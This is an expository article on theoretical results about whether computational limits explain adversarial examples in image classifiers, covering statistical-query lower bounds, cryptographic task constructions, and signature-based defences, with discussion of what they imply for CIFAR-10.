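Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has improved as training has used more computing power. The training images may therefore already contain enough information to build a much more robust classifier, but in a form that no practical algorithm can extract. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list this as one of four possible explanations for adversarial examples. The others are that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm.

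"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" constructs a task with two classes to show that computation can be the obstacle to robustness. A simple linear classifier is accurate on this task, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. But a broad family of learning algorithms would need exponentially many steps to find one.

### Few examples but many candidates

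Suppose a learner has a list of candidate classifiers and knows that one of them is perfectly robust. It can test every candidate on the training pictures and discard any that an attack within the budget could fool on even one picture. A candidate with a robust error above 10% remains on the list after N pictures with probability below 0.9^N. If the list has 2^3,072 candidates, about 20,300 pictures are enough to remove all such candidates with 99% probability, which is fewer than half the pictures in CIFAR-10's training set.

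The number of pictures needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but every candidate on the list must be checked, and here there are about 10^925. Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version in which even the best candidate makes some errors. For the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, their result implies that on the order of n examples are enough.

The theorem doesn't establish that 50,000 photographs are enough. When a neural-network generator can imitate the classes, the guarantee requires a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of weights in the generator times the number of layers, and image generators often have tens of millions of weights. The theorem also doesn't help with the randomly labelled grid of Li and colleagues, where the logarithm of the number of possible labellings is about 10^3,600.

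### A difference hidden in a few directions

In the task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, the two classes differ only along a few hidden directions of the input space. In all other directions, both follow the same Gaussian distribution. Along a hidden direction, the values of each class cluster around certain points, like the teeth of a comb, and these points are different for the two classes.

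A small example shows why the two classes are hard to tell apart. Let the first class take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. Let the second take the value 0 with probability two thirds, and −√3 and √3 (about ±1.73) with probability one sixth each. For both classes the average value is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for the first class and 3 for the second. Classes with more possible values can match the Gaussian to higher powers. With ten values in one class and eleven in the other, the averages can agree up to the 19th power.

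Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly, because an attacker has to move an input from one set of teeth to the other in most of those directions at once. But a learner has to find the directions first. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a hidden one is typically about 0.018. With the ten- and eleven-tooth combs, projecting onto the random direction multiplies the difference between the classes by about 0.018^20, or 10⁻³⁵, so the classes look like identical Gaussians unless the learner tries a direction almost exactly aligned with a hidden one.

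Bubeck and colleagues then add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, which makes ordinary classification trivial. An attacker with a budget above ρ can overwrite this coordinate, so the learner again has to find the hidden directions.

### Learning from averages

Their lower bound applies to the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A learner in this model chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples, but it can use earlier answers to choose its next function. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, fits this description because each step relies on an average over examples. Obtaining T answers with error τ from real data takes roughly T/τ² examples.

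For inputs with n coordinates, Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning takes at least 2^(n^c) queries, for some constant c > 0. This holds even if τ is exponentially small, a precision that no dataset of reasonable size could provide. The proof uses exponentially many possible hidden subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. A single query can reveal a difference from the Gaussian for only a tiny fraction of them, so for almost every choice of subspace, the learner gets answers consistent with two plain Gaussians until it has made exponentially many queries.

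The statistical-query bound doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbor classification, which copies the label of the closest example. Bubeck and colleagues expect that method to fail too, because distances to the two classes have very similar distributions, but they don't prove it. Algorithms that solve linear equations are known to avoid such bounds. For example, each label might indicate whether an unknown subset of an example's 3,072 bits contains an odd number of ones. Statistical-query algorithms take exponentially long to find the subset, but Gaussian elimination finds it from slightly more than 3,072 examples.

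The constant c is also unspecified, so the theorem gives no number of queries for a CIFAR-10-sized image. Bubeck and colleagues regard proving a similar result for natural distributions as the most important open question. They note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would be.

### A robust classifier that needs a key

Cryptography can rule out every efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposes a task based on strings that look random to anyone who doesn't know the factors of a certain large number. It claims that someone with the factors could classify efficiently even after large changes to the string. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran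 and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that the known method needs the string almost intact. The method handles a fixed number of flipped bits by trying every possible correction, which takes too long when many bits are flipped.

Degwekar and colleagues avoid this problem with an error-correcting code. Their simplest task uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which turns any string x into one bit. Anyone with the secret key k can compute that bit quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict it for a new x better than by guessing, however many other values it has seen. They make the examples as follows:

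1. Pick a random string x and compute F_k(x).
2. For class 0, write F_k(x) after x. For class 1, write the opposite bit.
3. Encode the result with a code that can recover it after an attacker flips up to an eighth of the encoded bits.
4. Put the class label, 0 or 1, in front as one extra bit.

An ordinary classifier reads the first bit and is always right. An attacker can erase that information by setting the bit to 0 in every example, which takes at most one flip per example. Only the comparison with F_k(x) then reveals the class. A classifier with the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, recomputes F_k(x) and checks whether the last bit matches. If the encoded part is 3,072 bits long, this classifier withstands 384 flips. A learner without the key would have to predict F_k(x), so it can't do better than guessing after a single flip.

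The keyed classifier needs the code because, without it, an attacker could flip one bit of x and F_k would give an unrelated answer.

The learner is limited by computation rather than data. Suppose the key has 256 bits. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so 263 examples single out the right one with 99% probability. But no known method of finding it is much faster than trying all 2^256 keys, at least for a well-designed function. The result depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

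### Hard to learn and hard to evaluate

The keyed task is hard to learn because the short, fast program that classifies robustly is difficult to find. Other tasks are hard to evaluate, meaning that no fast robust program exists and even someone who knows everything about the two classes can't classify attacked inputs in a reasonable time.

Bubeck and colleagues give a simple example of the second kind. One class consists of random strings of 3,072 bits, and the other consists of outputs from a pseudorandom generator that stretches 1,536 random bits to 3,072. The generator has so few possible outputs that nearly every random string differs from all of them in at least 330 places. A computer with unlimited time could compare an input with every output and classify it correctly after an attacker flipped 160 bits. But no efficient algorithm can separate the classes, even without an attack.

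Degwekar and colleagues keep ordinary classification easy by again putting the label at the front of each example. They replace F_k with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute correctly on noticeably more than half of its inputs. Such functions provably exist, since almost any randomly chosen function is one, so this version needs no cryptographic assumption. However, producing the examples may take as long as classifying them robustly. Using a one-way function that never maps two strings to the same result avoids this problem, because the person making the data can start from the solution and quickly work forwards.

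Changing the attacker's budget can move nearly the same task from one kind of hardness to the other. In another construction by Degwekar and colleagues, one class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Solving linear equations separates the two classes. If an attacker flips a number of random bits proportional to the square root of the codeword's length, a classifier with secret information about the code still works, but no efficient learner can find that information. If the attacker flips a fixed fraction of the bits, they assume that no short piece of information about the code would help. Both statements depend on the conjectured difficulty of decoding random codes.

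### Cryptography from failed learning

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. One-way functions must exist if some classifier gets at least 90% of each of two classes right under every attack within the budget, but one efficient attack keeps every efficiently learned classifier at 60% or below.

To prove this, they run the attack on examples from both classes, which produces two collections of attacked examples. The two collections differ, because the robust classifier can tell them apart. But no efficient algorithm can do so reliably, because such an algorithm would be a better classifier than the assumption allows. A standard theorem in cryptography turns any such pair of collections into a one-way function.

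A task and its robust classifier already work somewhat like a cipher. The sender encodes each bit, 0 or 1, by attacking an example from the class with that number, and only the owner of the robust classifier can read the message. For public-key encryption, the sender also needs a supply of fresh examples, and someone must be able to create the task and its robust classifier together. A natural task may not meet either requirement.

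They call this a win-win result because it yields either efficient robust learning or new cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification gave rise to cryptography. They optimistically infer that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm yet.

The theorem supports that optimism only in part, because it requires a single attack that works against every classifier. Attackers of image networks normally compute a new change for each network. Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether failure against such tailored attacks would also yield one-way functions. For any time limit, they can construct one attack that defeats every classifier running within that limit, but the attack's running time grows with the limit, so it is not enough for the proof. As far as anyone has proved, then, every efficient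 learner could fail to be robust on photographs without this producing any cryptography.

### Hardness that protects the classifier

Attackers have limited computing power too. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use this limit in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* to protect a classifier that has adversarial examples. They use digital signatures, which are short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with the matching public key.

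Each input in the task consists of the original data x, a signature for x, and a public key encoded with an error-correcting code. The classifier first checks the signature. If it is valid, an ordinary, vulnerable classifier labels x. Otherwise, the classifier reports tampering. An attacker who changes x needs a new signature, and forging one is infeasible. The error-correcting code ensures that substituting a public key whose secret key the attacker knows would take more flips than the budget allows. Changing only the signature does not change x or its label.

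An attacker with unlimited time could find an adversarial version of x and then try every possible signature until one fits. Signatures are short, so the total change stays small. The protected classifier is therefore about as vulnerable to such an attacker as the original one. Efficient attackers, however, can hardly raise its error above the ordinary rate.

Garg and colleagues construct a task for systems that must give an answer even when they detect tampering. An input belongs to class 1 if it carries valid signatures, repeated many times, and to class 0 if it carries invalid ones. The classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. To change the answer from 1 to 0, an attacker must spoil every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. To change it from 0 to 1, the attacker must forge a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can do this for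 every input in class 0, which makes the classifier wrong half the time.

They also show that this kind of protection requires computationally hard problems to exist. A logical formula can express whether some change within the budget fools a given classifier. If such changes exist much more often than efficient attackers can find them, then someone can generate formulas that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve.

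Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers. The signature method is a poor model for an image classifier because it rejects every altered picture, including one that has only been compressed or cropped. Ordinary image networks have no comparable protection, since gradient-based attacks usually find adversarial examples quickly. Hardness also can't help on some of the distributions from the 2018 theorems. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of them that, when the components of an input are independent and distance is the number of changed components, an efficient attacker can find the adversarial examples that concentration guarantees.

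Some reported robust accuracy may nevertheless reflect the limits of the attacks used to measure it. An image counts as robust if AutoAttack fails to find an adversarial example for it, but a longer search might find one. The guarantees that Chen and colleagues computed for their diffusion classifier hold however much computing power the attacker has.

### Whether photographs hide a cipher

The examples in the keyed task would look much like static if drawn as black and white pixels. Two nearly identical strings x have unrelated values of F_k, so the training examples don't help a network predict the value for a new string. Photographs are not known to behave this way. A picture of a cat usually still shows a cat when the animal moves slightly, and what a network learns from some cats helps it recognise others.

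Robust training on CIFAR-10 also gives different results from the keyed task, where no efficient learner does better than guessing under attack. The best trained networks are right more than 70% of the time under attacks at the usual perturbation sizes, compared with 10% for guessing, so efficient algorithms can already get most of the way to a robust classifier. The remaining errors could still be computationally hard to remove, but none of these constructions gives a reason to think so.

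The evidence against a computational barrier is weaker at larger perturbation budgets, where adversarial training on images of planes, birds and ships left error far above the minimum that Dai and colleagues calculated, even on the training images. That gap looks more like a computational barrier, but the result covers only one training method.

The extra label bit is the most realistic part of the constructions, since photographs also seem to contain faint cues that make ordinary classification easier and that an attacker can overwrite. In the keyed task, the label bit makes ordinary learning easy, but robust learning is hard because of the cipher that remains when the bit is overwritten. If an attacker erases the faint cues from a photograph, the shapes that people recognise are still there, and networks can learn from those.

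People recognise photographs quickly and have mostly withstood the small attacks tried so far, so running a robust classifier for photographs is unlikely to be computationally hard at the usual perturbation budgets. This doesn't show that an algorithm can learn such a classifier efficiently from labelled pictures. In the keyed task, someone who holds the key also classifies quickly, but that doesn't help anyone else find the key. Human vision developed through evolution and years of seeing objects move, so people may start with information that a training set doesn't supply.

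All these hardness theorems describe how the computation needed for learning grows with input size, so they don't determine how much is needed for images of one fixed size. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues comes closest to giving an estimate for CIFAR-10, though a better algorithm might need much less computation than it predicts. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also improved slightly with each increase in computation so far, whereas a learner in the keyed task would keep guessing until it had enough computation to find the key.
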